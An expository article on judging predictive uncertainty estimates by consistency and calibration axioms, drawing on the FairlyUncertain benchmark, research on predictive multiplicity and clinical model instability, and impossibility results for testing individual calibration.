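# Consistency and calibration of predictive uncertainty estimates

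## Uncertainty estimates and the proposal to judge them by two axioms

A predictive model takes a description of a case and returns a guess about something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay or how a student will score on a test. Many models also return an uncertainty estimate, a second number for how far the outcome is likely to differ from the guess. Researchers have devised many ways to produce these estimates but agree much less on how to judge them.

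In October 2024 Lucas Rosenblatt and R. Teal Witter proposed that uncertainty estimates should meet two requirements, which they called axioms. The first, consistency, is that similar training procedures should give similar estimates. The second, calibration, is that the stated uncertainty should equal the actual variability of the outcome. They built both into FairlyUncertain, a benchmark for research on fair prediction. A benchmark is a fixed collection of data sets and tests for comparing methods.

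### A prediction and its spread

In Rosenblatt and Witter's example, two students have the same expected test score, but the first student's results stay close to it while the second's vary widely. For illustration, let both expected scores be 75, with a standard deviation of 3 points for the first student and 15 for the second. A model that returns only the expected score, μ, can't distinguish the two students, but one that also returns the standard deviation, σ, can. If scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark is 60, the first student practically never fails, while the second fails about one test in six.

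The quantity that σ estimates is the square root of a conditional variance. Write X for the features, meaning the recorded facts about a case, and Y for the outcome. Then

σ²(x) = Var(Y | X = x) = E[ (Y − E[Y | X = x])² | X = x ],

the average squared distance between the outcome and its expected value among cases with features x. Statisticians call the variability heteroscedastic when it differs from case to case, as it does for the two students. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p the variance is p(1 − p), so σ peaks at 0.5 when p is one half and falls to zero as p nears 0 or 1.

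Earlier work on fair regression (regression is the prediction of a continuous quantity) mostly reported quantiles, the end points of an interval that should contain the outcome with a chosen probability. Rosenblatt and Witter object that two quite different distributions can share a mean and the same quantiles. They are right, but two different distributions can also share a mean and standard deviation, unless one assumes the distribution's shape. They assume a normal distribution in part of the benchmark and note that whether this is valid depends on the setting.

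A model learns from training data, which are cases with known outcomes, and its developer holds back other cases as test data to check it. Before training, the developer also chooses hyperparameters, settings such as the maximum depth of a decision tree (a model that sorts cases by a chain of simple questions). None of the training cases comes with a σ attached, so it is worth seeing how a model can learn one at all. The neural networks that Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, used for regression had two outputs, μ and σ², and training minimized, over all the training cases, the sum of

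½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

The first term penalizes a large σ, and the second penalizes a small σ where the error is large. For a group of cases that the network cannot distinguish, the loss is lowest when σ² equals their average squared error, so σ reflects errors pooled across the group.

The other common route is an ensemble, several models for the same task, whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate. The models need some source of difference. In bagging, each one trains on its own bootstrap sample: N random draws, with replacement, from the N training cases, which leaves it with about 63% of the distinct cases. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that random starting values and a random order of the data were enough for neural networks. They also joined the two routes. With M networks, the combined variance is

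σ\*² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ\*²,

where μ\* is the average of the M predictions. This works out as the average variance that the networks state, plus the variance of their predictions around μ\*. The two parts can come apart completely. Suppose five networks all give the erratic student μ = 75 and σ = 15. Their disagreement is zero, and a developer who used disagreement alone would report no uncertainty about the less predictable of the two students. On a toy problem with 20 training points, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did find disagreement alone inferior to a learned variance.

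### Chance and ignorance

The two parts of that sum correspond roughly to the field's standard distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is variability that remains however much data one collects on the same features. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or an imperfect model, and more data can reduce it. A coin toss is the usual example of aleatoric uncertainty. To illustrate epistemic uncertainty, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure of the answer as of the coin toss, but can resolve that uncertainty by checking a dictionary.

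The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the choice of features. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when described by one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added, so the apparent randomness came from the missing feature. They add that including more features usually lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit. In the school example, hours of sleep before the test might explain part of the second student's scatter. The line also depends on the choice of model, since a richer model can often resolve what a simpler one treats as irreducible noise, according to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026). "The true σ" therefore always means the true σ given the recorded features.

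The terminology is also somewhat inconsistent. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that researchers have used "aleatoric" for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data and an average over a model's own predictions. None of these need equal the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data. They propose starting from the decision someone has to make and a loss function, which measures how bad each mistake would be. From these they derive a measure of the model's uncertainty, which they distinguish from the dispersion of the data. In those terms, the calibration axiom requires the model's uncertainty to match the dispersion of the data, a requirement that would be trivial if the two were the same by definition.

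### No answer key

We can check a prediction μ against the outcome, but we have no observed value of σ to check an estimate against. As Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out, the true uncertainty is usually unavailable. This is because each case normally happens only once. If the student with μ = 75 scores 79, the error of 4 points is unremarkable whether σ is 3 or 15. The squared error equals σ² on average, but for bell-curve outcomes its standard deviation is √2 times σ², so a single squared error is a poor estimate of σ².

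Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, discuss the same difficulty for probabilities. Five-year survival after a cancer diagnosis is not a repeatable event. If the record holds only a few coarse features, such as age and tumor shape, many patients have identical records and one can count how many survived. If the record also includes a genome, every patient is unique, so there is no group of identical patients in which to count survivors.

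Their starkest example assigns a probability of 1 to half of all individuals and 0 to the other half, in such a way that no efficient procedure can tell the halves apart. A model that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 is then wrong about every person. Its σ is also 0.5 for everyone, when the true σ is 0, and no feasible test on outcomes can detect either error.

This does not make all estimates equally good. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) calls individual probabilities "fundamentally unknowable" but proves that when two models of them disagree substantially, the data can show at least one to be wrong and improve it. Estimates can therefore fail tests even though nobody can confirm that they are correct. Axioms can provide such tests by stating properties that any correct σ would have.

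### Five sources of uncertainty

Rosenblatt and Witter distinguish five sources of uncertainty, labeled A to E. Sources A and B arise before training, in how outcomes come about and in what the data capture about them. Sources C, D and E arise in the learning pipeline, which is the whole randomized procedure, including its settings, that turns training data into a model. These three cover, for example, which cases end up in the training set, which hyperparameters the developer picks and which random numbers the training run draws.

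The term "learning pipeline" comes from *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021), which defines it as a procedure that takes a random state and outputs a model. The random state includes everything that could have turned out differently. The experiments varied two parts of it, the network's initial weights and whether one training example was included.

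With a single data sample, an analyst can estimate C to E by reshuffling the cases, changing the settings, drawing new random numbers, training again and measuring how much the results change. A and B cannot be estimated this way, because nobody can draw the same student's score on the same test a second time. σ should describe A and B, but it is tempting to measure C to E instead and present the result as the uncertainty of the outcome.

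Models can agree perfectly on a prediction even when the outcome is close to a coin toss. For example, if the data set is large and each person in a group has a 55% chance of repaying a loan, a hundred models trained on different subsamples may all predict repayment for everyone in the group.

### Why fairness research needed a standard

The proposal grew out of research that had begun to use uncertainty to decide who should get an automated decision. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 logistic regression models (a simple standard method for yes-or-no outcomes) on different subsamples of COMPAS, a data set of US defendants used to predict reoffending. All 100 models predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but they split evenly on another, so the prediction for that defendant would have depended on which model the developer happened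 to keep. When they repeated the exercise with random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, the predictions for nearly a quarter of the test cases were about as arbitrary as those for the second defendant.

Cooper and colleagues responded with an ensemble that abstains when its members disagree too much. Black and colleagues, who had medical and credit decisions in mind, had already built a similar one, called a selective ensemble. It returns the majority's answer only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that models are equally likely to give either answer. With ten models per ensemble, it abstained on 1 to 5% of cases in most of their experiments.

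In a system like this, an applicant with a low uncertainty estimate σ gets an automated decision, while one with a high σ goes to a loan officer or gets no decision. If a slightly deeper decision tree would have moved the applicant across the threshold, the arbitrariness has only shifted from the decision itself to who receives an automated one. This concern motivates the consistency axiom.

Calibration addresses the separate worry that the system gives a low σ to people whose outcomes vary widely, and so decides automatically where automatic decisions are least justified. Rosenblatt and Witter object that both abstaining ensembles tend to pick up artifacts of the learning pipeline (sources C to E) instead of variability in the outcome. Cooper and colleagues partly concede this, acknowledging that their measure of agreement ignores the observed outcomes and that models can agree perfectly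 and all be wrong.

FairlyUncertain runs these methods and several rivals on ten data sets that are common in fairness research. Five have yes-or-no outcomes, including COMPAS, a German credit file and census-based data on income. The other five have numerical outcomes and range in size from 747 infants with cognitive test scores to nearly 69,000 records of twin births. Rosenblatt and Witter include COMPAS to allow comparison with earlier work, but state serious concerns about any automation of criminal justice. The benchmark scores each method on the two axioms. It also tests how error rates and gaps between demographic groups change when a model abstains on its most uncertain cases, and whether reporting σ alongside μ changes how fair a regression model looks. The code is public as a Python package on PyPI, at version 0.0.1.

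### What "axiom" means here

Rosenblatt and Witter's axioms are requirements for evaluating methods, and a method can fail them, unlike axioms in mathematics, which are premises from which theorems follow. This usage is standard in related literature. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) introduces its axioms as desirable properties that any suitable measure of uncertainty should have, starting with the requirement that uncertainty never be negative.

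Requirements of this kind are open to dispute. *Position* (2025), a critique of how the field defines uncertainty, considers a learner who has narrowed the candidates down to two models that predict opposite answers with complete certainty. If epistemic uncertainty is defined as disagreement between candidates, it is at its maximum here. One published set of axioms, however, requires it to be almost zero because only two candidates are left. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) treats such axioms as constraints on the choice of loss function (the rule that scores errors) rather than on the uncertainty measure.

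Most of those axioms govern a formula that converts a distribution over possible models into a number, so a mathematician can check them on paper. Consistency and calibration concern the estimates a trained system produces, and checking them takes experiments. To test consistency, researchers retrain the system under slightly different conditions and compare the new estimates with the old ones, which requires no outcomes. Testing calibration does require outcomes, and because each case has only one, every practical test has to pool cases and compare their stated uncertainty with the spread of their outcomes.

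## Consistency: similar training procedures should give similar uncertainty

Consistency is the easier of the two axioms to check because it doesn't require outcomes. The harder part is deciding which training conditions count as only slightly different and how much the estimates may differ between them.

### From the learning pipeline to the axiom

In the formal version that Rosenblatt and Witter give, a learning pipeline has a list of hyperparameters, λ₁ to λₘ, and the model it produces returns a prediction and an uncertainty estimate σ for each person. Two pipelines are similar if all their hyperparameters are equal except one, and that one, number j, satisfies

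|λⱼ − λ′ⱼ| ≤ τⱼ

for some threshold τⱼ. The consistency axiom is that two similar pipelines, applied to the same data set, should give nearly the same σ for each person.

The axiom is justified because the true σ depends on the features and on how outcomes come about, not on the depth a developer chose for a decision tree. If a tree of depth 4 gives a student σ = 5 and a tree of depth 5 gives the same student σ = 12, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and we know this before seeing any test scores.

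The definition requires only that τⱼ take a "reasonable value", so whoever applies it must choose the threshold, and equal steps in a setting can change a model by different amounts. Going from depth 3 to depth 4 doubles the number of groups into which a tree can sort people, from 8 to 16. Going from 20 to 21 will usually change little on a data set of a thousand people, because the tree will have finished separating them before it gets that deep. Some settings aren't numbers, so they have no difference |λ − λ′| to compare with a threshold. One is the activation function of a neural network (the formula each unit applies to its input), which Rosenblatt and Witter mention as a choice that can alter uncertainty estimates substantially.

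Small changes can also add up. Suppose depths one step apart count as similar and "close" means within 1 point. The axiom then allows σ to differ by up to 7 points between depth 3 and depth 10, even though a developer might reasonably have picked either.

The choice of which hyperparameter to vary also matters. Rosenblatt and Witter look for settings that affect how a model makes its predictions without much affecting its error rate. Their experiments use XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. They vary the maximum depth and γ, which controls how readily a tree adds another split. They also make sure that accuracy is similar across the depths they test, so in practice similar accuracy takes the place of the threshold τ.

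The definition of similar pipelines doesn't include the random seed, which fixes the random draws in a training run. Two runs that differ only in their seed can still produce different models. These runs are as similar as two pipelines can be, so the difference between their uncertainty estimates provides a baseline for other comparisons. If σ changes by 2 points when only the seed changes, a 2-point change between depths is no evidence that depth matters.

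The axiom doesn't define "close" numerically. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that formalizing their axioms differently would lead to different tests.

### The benchmark's measure

To score a method, the benchmark trains it at several settings of one hyperparameter, with the other settings fixed, and records each person's σ at each setting. It then computes, for each person i, the standard deviation sᵢ of those estimates. The score is the largest of these,

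C = maxᵢ sᵢ,

so 0 is a perfect score. Rosenblatt and Witter repeat the exercise ten times and report the average score and its standard deviation.

The invented figures below apply the measure to three students and three tree depths. The standard deviations have n − 1 in the denominator.

| Student | σ at depth 3 | σ at depth 4 | σ at depth 5 | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ average σ |
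|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Average | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Erratic | 13 | 15 | 17 | 2 | 0.13 |

The score is 2, and it comes entirely from the erratic student. Relative to σ, though, the steady student's estimate is less stable, varying by 17% compared with 13% for the erratic student. The ranking of students by predictability is the same at every depth, so the variation wouldn't matter to an analyst who needs only that ranking.

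### What a good score can hide

A method that returns σ = 0 for every applicant at every setting is perfectly consistent. Rosenblatt and Witter give this example as their reason for adding a second axiom. Any other rule that ignores the training data is also perfectly consistent, such as σ = 10 for everyone, or σ equal to the last two digits of the applicant's file number. Consistency can show that estimates depend on the developer's choices, but not that they depend on anything relevant.

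The score also depends on scale. Multiplying every σ by a constant multiplies C by the same constant, so a developer who divided every σ by ten would cut the measured inconsistency in the table from 2 to 0.2. If the estimates were right before, they would now all be ten times too small. A method that understates uncertainty therefore has an advantage over one that states it correctly. Changing units also changes the score, so medical costs in thousands of dollars give a score a thousand times smaller than the same costs in dollars. For yes-or-no outcomes, a true standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, but the selective ensemble reports a p-value, which can go up to 1 and so has twice the range.

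Because C is a maximum, one person can determine it. Testing the same models on more people can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, so larger test sets tend to produce worse scores. All four regression methods in the benchmark score worst on Twins, the largest of the five regression data sets, though the data sets differ in much besides size. β-NLL, one of these methods, gives extra weight in training to cases with a large σ. Its average score on Twins was 3.26, against 0.11 or less on the other four data sets, and the standard deviation over the ten runs was 7.66. The score can't be negative, so a standard deviation that large means that one or two runs, each with a score set by a single person, contributed most of the average.

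The maximum is still worth checking, because an average can hide the people whose estimates are arbitrary. In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) trained a model on a data set of 13 million US home loans to predict late payment. They then used the model's own probabilities to draw new outcomes for the same borrowers, retrained on those outcomes many times, and took the variance of each borrower's predicted probability. For 98% of borrowers, the variance was below 0.0001, which is a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The maximum was 0.022, or a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Reporting only the maximum would make the model look far more erratic than it is for most borrowers. Rosenblatt and Witter also plot the distribution of sᵢ over all individuals, which is more informative than either the average or the maximum.

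A standard deviation across settings can also fall when more settings are tested, even if the disagreement is as wide as before. If a person's σ is 10 at one depth and 20 at another, s is 7.1. Adding an intermediate depth at which σ = 15 lowers s to 5. The range (largest minus smallest) can never shrink when settings are added. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers on disagreement among equally good models, checks measures from the literature for this property and reports that the range of a person's predicted probability has it but the standard deviation of scores does not.

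For yes-or-no outcomes, σ can stay the same even when the decision reverses. Suppose one setting gives an applicant a 40% chance of repaying a loan and a similar setting gives the same applicant 60%. Since σ = √(p(1 − p)), both settings give σ = √0.24 ≈ 0.49. The measured inconsistency is zero, yet a lender who approves everyone above 50% would reject the applicant under the first setting and approve them under the second. Rosenblatt and Witter note that two probabilities can share a σ, and stress that the axiom concerns uncertainty estimates, not predictions, so the axiom doesn't limit how far p may move.

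The shape of the curve adds to the problem because, with a 50% threshold, σ is most sensitive to p where the decision is least in doubt. The curve is almost flat near p = 0.5, where a small change in p can reverse the decision, so σ stays between 0.497 and 0.5 as p moves from 0.45 to 0.55. Near the ends the curve is steep, and moving p from 0.01 to 0.02 raises σ from 0.10 to 0.14, although the lender would reject the applicant in either case.

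### Rescaling and ranking

One way to fix the scale problem is to divide each person's standard deviation by that person's average σ, as in the last column of the table. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, doesn't change when every σ is multiplied by a constant. *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) uses it to describe how much a model's overall error score, rather than each σ, varies with the training seed. Across four seeds, the standard deviation was below 8% of the mean in every configuration.

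The ratio, when applied to σ itself, is undefined for a method that always returns zero, so that method no longer gets a perfect score. The ratio also becomes erratic for people whose σ is close to zero. Dividing by the average σ over everyone avoids this, but it treats a change from 1 to 3 the same as a change from 21 to 23. Both versions still give a perfect score to a method that returns σ = 10 for everybody.

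A rank-based measure compares how training runs order the cases by σ and ignores the size of σ. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) uses one on neural networks that predict aerodynamic drag in place of a full engineering simulation. For each of two uncertainty methods, it compares three training runs with different seeds. The Spearman correlation between runs was above 0.89 for the drag uncertainties. This correlation is 1 when two runs put the cases in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated.

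Rank correlation suits a system that abstains on, say, the most uncertain 10% of cases, because only the order of the σ values determines which cases those are. It is undefined when σ is constant, because there is no order to compare. It also stays at 1 if a change of setting doubles everyone's σ, which would matter a great deal to an engineer who uses σ to set a safety margin. Even when the correlation over a whole population is 0.9, many people can swap places around the cut-off. For a system that abstains, a more direct measure would be the number of people whom a change of setting moves across the abstention threshold.

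### Instability in clinical risk models

Medical statisticians have a similar count and a more fully specified procedure for measuring instability in models that estimate a patient's risk. They vary the training sample instead of the settings. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, distinguish four levels of stability in risk estimates: the average over the population, the distribution of risks, the estimates for a subgroup, and the estimate for an individual.

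Models trained in the same way can agree more closely on the average risk in a population than on the risk for one person. In one simulation, Riley and Collins trained 1,000 models, each on a different sample of 100 people from a population with an overall risk of 0.5. For 95% of the models, the average predicted risk was between about 0.42 and 0.58. For one individual whose true risk was about 0.5, the estimates ranged from 0.14 to 0.85.

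A developer with a single data set can't draw 1,000 fresh samples, so Riley and Collins recommend a bootstrap:

1. Develop the model and record its predicted risk p̂ᵢ for each patient i.
2. Draw a sample of the same size from the data, with replacement.
3. Repeat the whole development process on that sample, including any tuning or selection of variables.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of the original patients.
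5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 bootstrap models.

An instability plot then shows each patient's bootstrap predictions on the vertical axis against the original prediction on the horizontal axis. With a stable model the points lie close to the diagonal. The numerical summary for a patient is the mean absolute prediction error,

MAPEᵢ = (1/B) Σ_b |p̂_bi − p̂ᵢ|,

where B is the number of bootstrap models and p̂_bi is the prediction of model b. Despite the word "error", the formula contains no outcomes. It measures only how far the predictions move.

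Riley and Collins tried this on data from 40,830 heart attack patients, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. A logistic regression fitted to the full data had an average MAPE of 0.0027, and no patient's value was above about 0.02. For one fitted to 300 randomly chosen patients, the average was 0.03 and the largest value was 0.17.

The stability of the estimates also depended on the model's settings. On 752 patients, a random forest with unlimited tree depth, the software's default, had an average MAPE of 0.047. Limiting the depth to 3 reduced it to 0.019. A method that the benchmark tested only at shallow depths could therefore look more consistent than it would at greater depths. Recalibration, which developers use to improve calibration, made the estimates less stable. When Riley and Collins set aside 300 of the 752 patients to recalibrate the depth-3 forest, its MAPE rose to 0.045, mainly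 because fewer patients remained for training.

George and colleagues work out a simple case that shows why sample size has so much influence. Suppose a group of n people share the same features and the same probability p, and the model predicts from that group alone. Over repeated draws of the outcomes, the variance of the predicted probability is approximately

p(1 − p) / n,

which is σ² divided by n. With p = 0.5, the prediction has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in a group of 50 and 0.7 points in a group of 5,000, while σ is 0.5 in both. More data makes the prediction stable without making the outcome any more predictable. The formula also means that small demographic groups get less stable predictions. Riley and Collins compared men and women for one of the models they trained on 752 patients and found an average MAPE of 0.017 for men and 0.027 for women. They considered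 this difference small but warned that larger ones may appear when one group's sample is much smaller.

The usual summary statistics don't reveal this kind of instability. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 500 of the heart attack patients and judged it by the c-statistic. If each patient who died is paired with each who survived, the c-statistic is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died. It was between 0.77 and 0.82 for 95% of the bootstrap models. But for a patient to whom the original model gave a risk of 0.2, the bootstrap models gave risks from about 0 to 0.8. For models trained on the full data, the range was 0.15 to 0.25.

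These studies measure predicted risk rather than σ, but for a yes-or-no outcome the risk determines σ. If a patient's estimated risk varies from 0 to 0.8, σ varies from 0 to 0.5, its entire possible range.

Riley and colleagues also measure instability in decisions. Their classification instability index is the share of bootstrap models that would put a patient on the other side of a treatment threshold from the original model. With a threshold of 0.1 and 500 training patients, some people with an original risk of 0.2 had a 15 to 20% chance of falling below the threshold. But an estimate that varies between 0.3 and 1 may be harmless if doctors treat everyone above 0.1. The consistency axiom leaves open how close two estimates must be. These examples suggest that they are close enough if they lead to the same decision, so the required closeness depends on how the estimates are used.

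### Equally accurate models that disagree

Models show predictive multiplicity when they have about the same overall accuracy but give different predictions for the same people. The results in *The Role of Hyperparameters in Predictive Multiplicity* illustrate why the restriction to equally accurate models is important. Cavus, Woźnica and Biecek (2025) trained six kinds of model on 21 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, once with default settings and many times with other settings. For each kind, they recorded the largest share of the default model's predictions that any one other setting changed. Averaged over the data sets, this share was 4% for k-nearest neighbor (which predicts from the most similar training cases), 21% for random forests and 61.5% for XGBoost.

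The XGBoost figure is less alarming for a benchmark built on XGBoost than it looks, because the most extreme settings probably produced poor models that wouldn't count as similar to the default under any sensible threshold. When two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so two models that disagree on 61.5% of cases can't both be more than about 69% accurate.

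The same study also found that models with the same performance could differ widely in how many of the default model's predictions they changed, so matching on accuracy doesn't guarantee similar behavior. When Cavus and colleagues varied one setting at a time, XGBoost's predictions changed most with alpha, which sets the strength of a penalty on complex models. Maximum depth, the setting Rosenblatt and Witter varied, had a smaller effect. The study looked at predictions and not at σ, but it suggests that varying alpha instead might give worse consistency scores.

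Changing only the random seed can make similarly accurate networks disagree on many test cases. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks, varying only the initial weights, only the order of the training data, only dropout (the random switching-off of units during training), or all three. They measured ambiguity, the share of test cases on which at least two networks of near-equal accuracy disagree. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ambiguity reached about 50%, although the networks' accuracies clustered tightly around 86%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures on which the networks were about 93% accurate, ambiguity was typically below 20%.

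However, ambiguity is a worst-case measure, because a case counts as ambiguous if even one of the 100 networks disagrees. The 50% figure therefore doesn't mean that half of all predictions are arbitrary. Any two networks that are 86% accurate can disagree on at most 28% of cases, since at least one must be wrong whenever they disagree. Apicella and colleagues also computed the share of disagreeing pairs for each case. On several data sets, a small subset of cases accounted for most of the disagreement, while on the two image sets it was more widespread. On the tabular data sets, the initial weights generally caused more disagreement than data order or dropout did.

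The consequences of inconsistency are clearer in medical imaging. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image, in batches of 50 that differed only in the initial weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, with 1,000 models, a statistical test could distinguish only two from the most accurate model in their batch. Yet the share of images whose diagnosis depended on those initial weights ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. For some images, all 50 models gave the same wrong diagnosis. Lockfisch and colleagues conclude that such agreement can reflect a bias that the models share. The constant σ revealed the same limitation in the axiom.

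Researchers who retrain a model and examine its uncertainty often report averages. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026), for instance, describes retraining every model in its main comparison with a second seed and compares the ratio of stated spread to actual error, which should be 1. The ratio went from 1.07 to 1.06 in one comparison and from 1.31 to 1.27 in another. These small changes suggest that the average is stable, but the ratio could stay the same while the estimates for individual cases rose and fell.

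### Language models

A user can word the same question to a language model in different ways, an option that has no counterpart in a table of loan applicants. Rewording changes the input rather than the training, so the axiom does not strictly cover it, but the same reasoning applies. If two wordings mean the same thing, they have the same right answer, and a difference in confidence comes from the wording.

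Answers often fail this test. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports that paraphrasing questions about pathology slides changed between 8% and 23% of the answers from four systems, with no detectable effect on accuracy. The changes don't show up in accuracy because answers that turn from right to wrong offset those that turn from wrong to right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) therefore measures the two kinds of change separately. It also computes the share of questions that get at least two different answers across paraphrases, which is the ambiguity measure applied to different wordings instead of different models.

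*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's stated confidence depends on the user's attitude by putting criticism, approval or an irrelevant remark before an unchanged task, with three versions of each. The benchmark's measure could easily be applied to such data by calculating the standard deviation of the stated confidence across the versions for each question, then looking at the distribution of these standard deviations over questions.

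Retraining is harder to study because training a large language model many times is very expensive. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a task, is cheaper to repeat. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates the risk of inconsistency with the example of a model fine-tuned with two random seeds. Both versions are 60% accurate, but their predictions match on 20% of the cases. This is the smallest possible overlap, because two models that are each right on 60% of the cases must both be right on at least 20% of them.

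Another option is to keep the language model fixed and retrain only the part that estimates uncertainty. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network that reads a language model's internal states and gives each claim in its answer an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. The network learns from labels that record how often repeated samples from the language model fail to support the claim. Its scores differed from these labels by 0.11 to 0.13 on average, depending on the language model. Retraining the network could change the scores of individual claims even if that average stayed the same. Two networks that are each off by 0.12 on average can differ from each other by up to 0.24 on average, enough to move many claims from fairly safe to doubtful.

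## Calibration: the stated spread should match the actual spread

The consistency axiom compares uncertainty estimates only with one another. The calibration axiom compares them with the variability of outcomes. Rosenblatt and Witter write it as

Var(y | x, a) = σ².

The left side is the conditional variance of the outcome y among everyone with the same features, including people outside the data set. The right side is the square of the model's estimate, σ. The features in x are ordinary ones, such as hours of study, and those in a are protected attributes, such as race or sex. Exact calibration means that the equality holds for every combination of x and a, so a σ that is right for two demographic groups combined but wrong for each group separately is not exactly calibrated.

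The prediction μ doesn't appear in the equation. The variance is the spread around the true expected outcome, so a model can predict badly and still satisfy the axiom. Suppose some students have a true expected score of 90 and a true standard deviation of 3, and a model gives them μ = 75 and σ = 3. The σ is right even though the prediction is 15 points too low. An analyst, however, observes only the errors y − μ, and these mix the two things:

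E[(y − μ)² | x, a] = Var(y | x, a) + (E[y | x, a] − μ)².

For these students the sum is 9 + 225 = 234, so the typical error is about 15.3 points. The mean squared error equals the true variance only where the predictions are right on average.

Rosenblatt and Witter add that estimates fail the axiom if they are wrong on average. This is true, but estimates that are right on average can still be wrong for every person.

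### Two worlds with the same rain

Half the squared difference between two outcomes with the same features is a crude but unbiased estimate of σ². When records are detailed, however, two outcomes rarely have exactly the same features.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein illustrate this drawback with two imaginary worlds in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. In both, the only feature is the date, and the outcome is whether it rains. In the first world, the chance of rain is 50% every day. In the second, God picked the rainy days at random before time began, so each day's chance of rain is either 0 or 1. The true σ is 0.5 every day in the first world and 0 in the second.

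Any given record of wet and dry days is equally likely in both worlds. A forecaster who states a 50% chance and σ = 0.5 every day is exactly calibrated in the first world and wrong about every day in the second, even though the evidence is the same. A longer record doesn't help, because past days carry no information about future ones. More computing power, which was the limit in Dwork and colleagues' similar example, doesn't help either. If the same date could happen twice, the two results would always agree in the second world but only half the time in the first, so a few repeated dates would be enough to distinguish the two worlds.

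### What no test can establish

*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) proves a theorem that generalizes the rain example. The theorem covers any test that takes a finite data set and a forecaster and returns yes or no on whether the forecaster is right for each individual. Suppose that feature values never repeat and that the test returns yes with some probability κ. Suppose also that one outcome is drawn in advance for every possible set of features, each from its true distribution, and then fixed forever. Nothing is then random once the features are known.

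A data set from a randomly chosen frozen world has the same distribution as one from the original world, so the probability of a yes, averaged over the frozen worlds, is κ. At least one frozen world must therefore have a probability of κ or more. In that world the forecaster is badly wrong, because it predicts a spread for outcomes that have none. Zhao and colleagues note that the argument also works if the outcomes keep a small amount of randomness, so the true variance can't be known. No learning method can guarantee exact calibration either, since the guarantee would itself serve as a test.

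Suppose a method gives each person an interval that should contain that person's true probability p 95% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. Barber proved in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) that if features never repeat, the interval must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. In a population where everyone has p = 0.5, half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so the interval must include each end point at least 90% of the time. Barber's lower bound on the average length is then 0.95, out of a possible 1, and it is the same for a thousand cases as for a billion. An interval for p that runs from 0 to 1 allows every possible value of σ, from 0 to 0.5.

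Numerical outcomes are no easier, because intervals guaranteed to contain the outcome with the right frequency at each separate feature value, for any distribution, have infinite expected length when features don't repeat. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews earlier proofs of this result, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) rederives it.

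*Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows how much repetition is needed for narrow intervals around an expected outcome that lies between 0 and 1. Let n be the number of cases and M the number of feature combinations that account for most of the population. The intervals can't shrink below a fixed width if M is far above n², but if M is far below n² they can shrink, at best in proportion to M^(1/4) / n^(1/2). The threshold depends on n² because n cases form about n²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/M if the combinations are equally common. With 1,000 applicants and 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million combinations and the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.5. With ten such features, it is nearly 500. Real features are more favorable because many combinations are very rare, so the others repeat more often.

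Without repetition, estimating σ requires an assumption. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows the same scatter of points twice, first with a smooth curve through the middle and then with a jagged curve that passes close to every point. If the smooth curve is correct, the outcomes are noisy and σ is large, whereas σ is close to zero if the jagged curve is correct. An analyst can rule out the jagged curve by assuming that similar people have similar expected outcomes, but the data can't confirm that assumption. It also becomes less useful as the number of features grows, because fewer people are then similar to one another.

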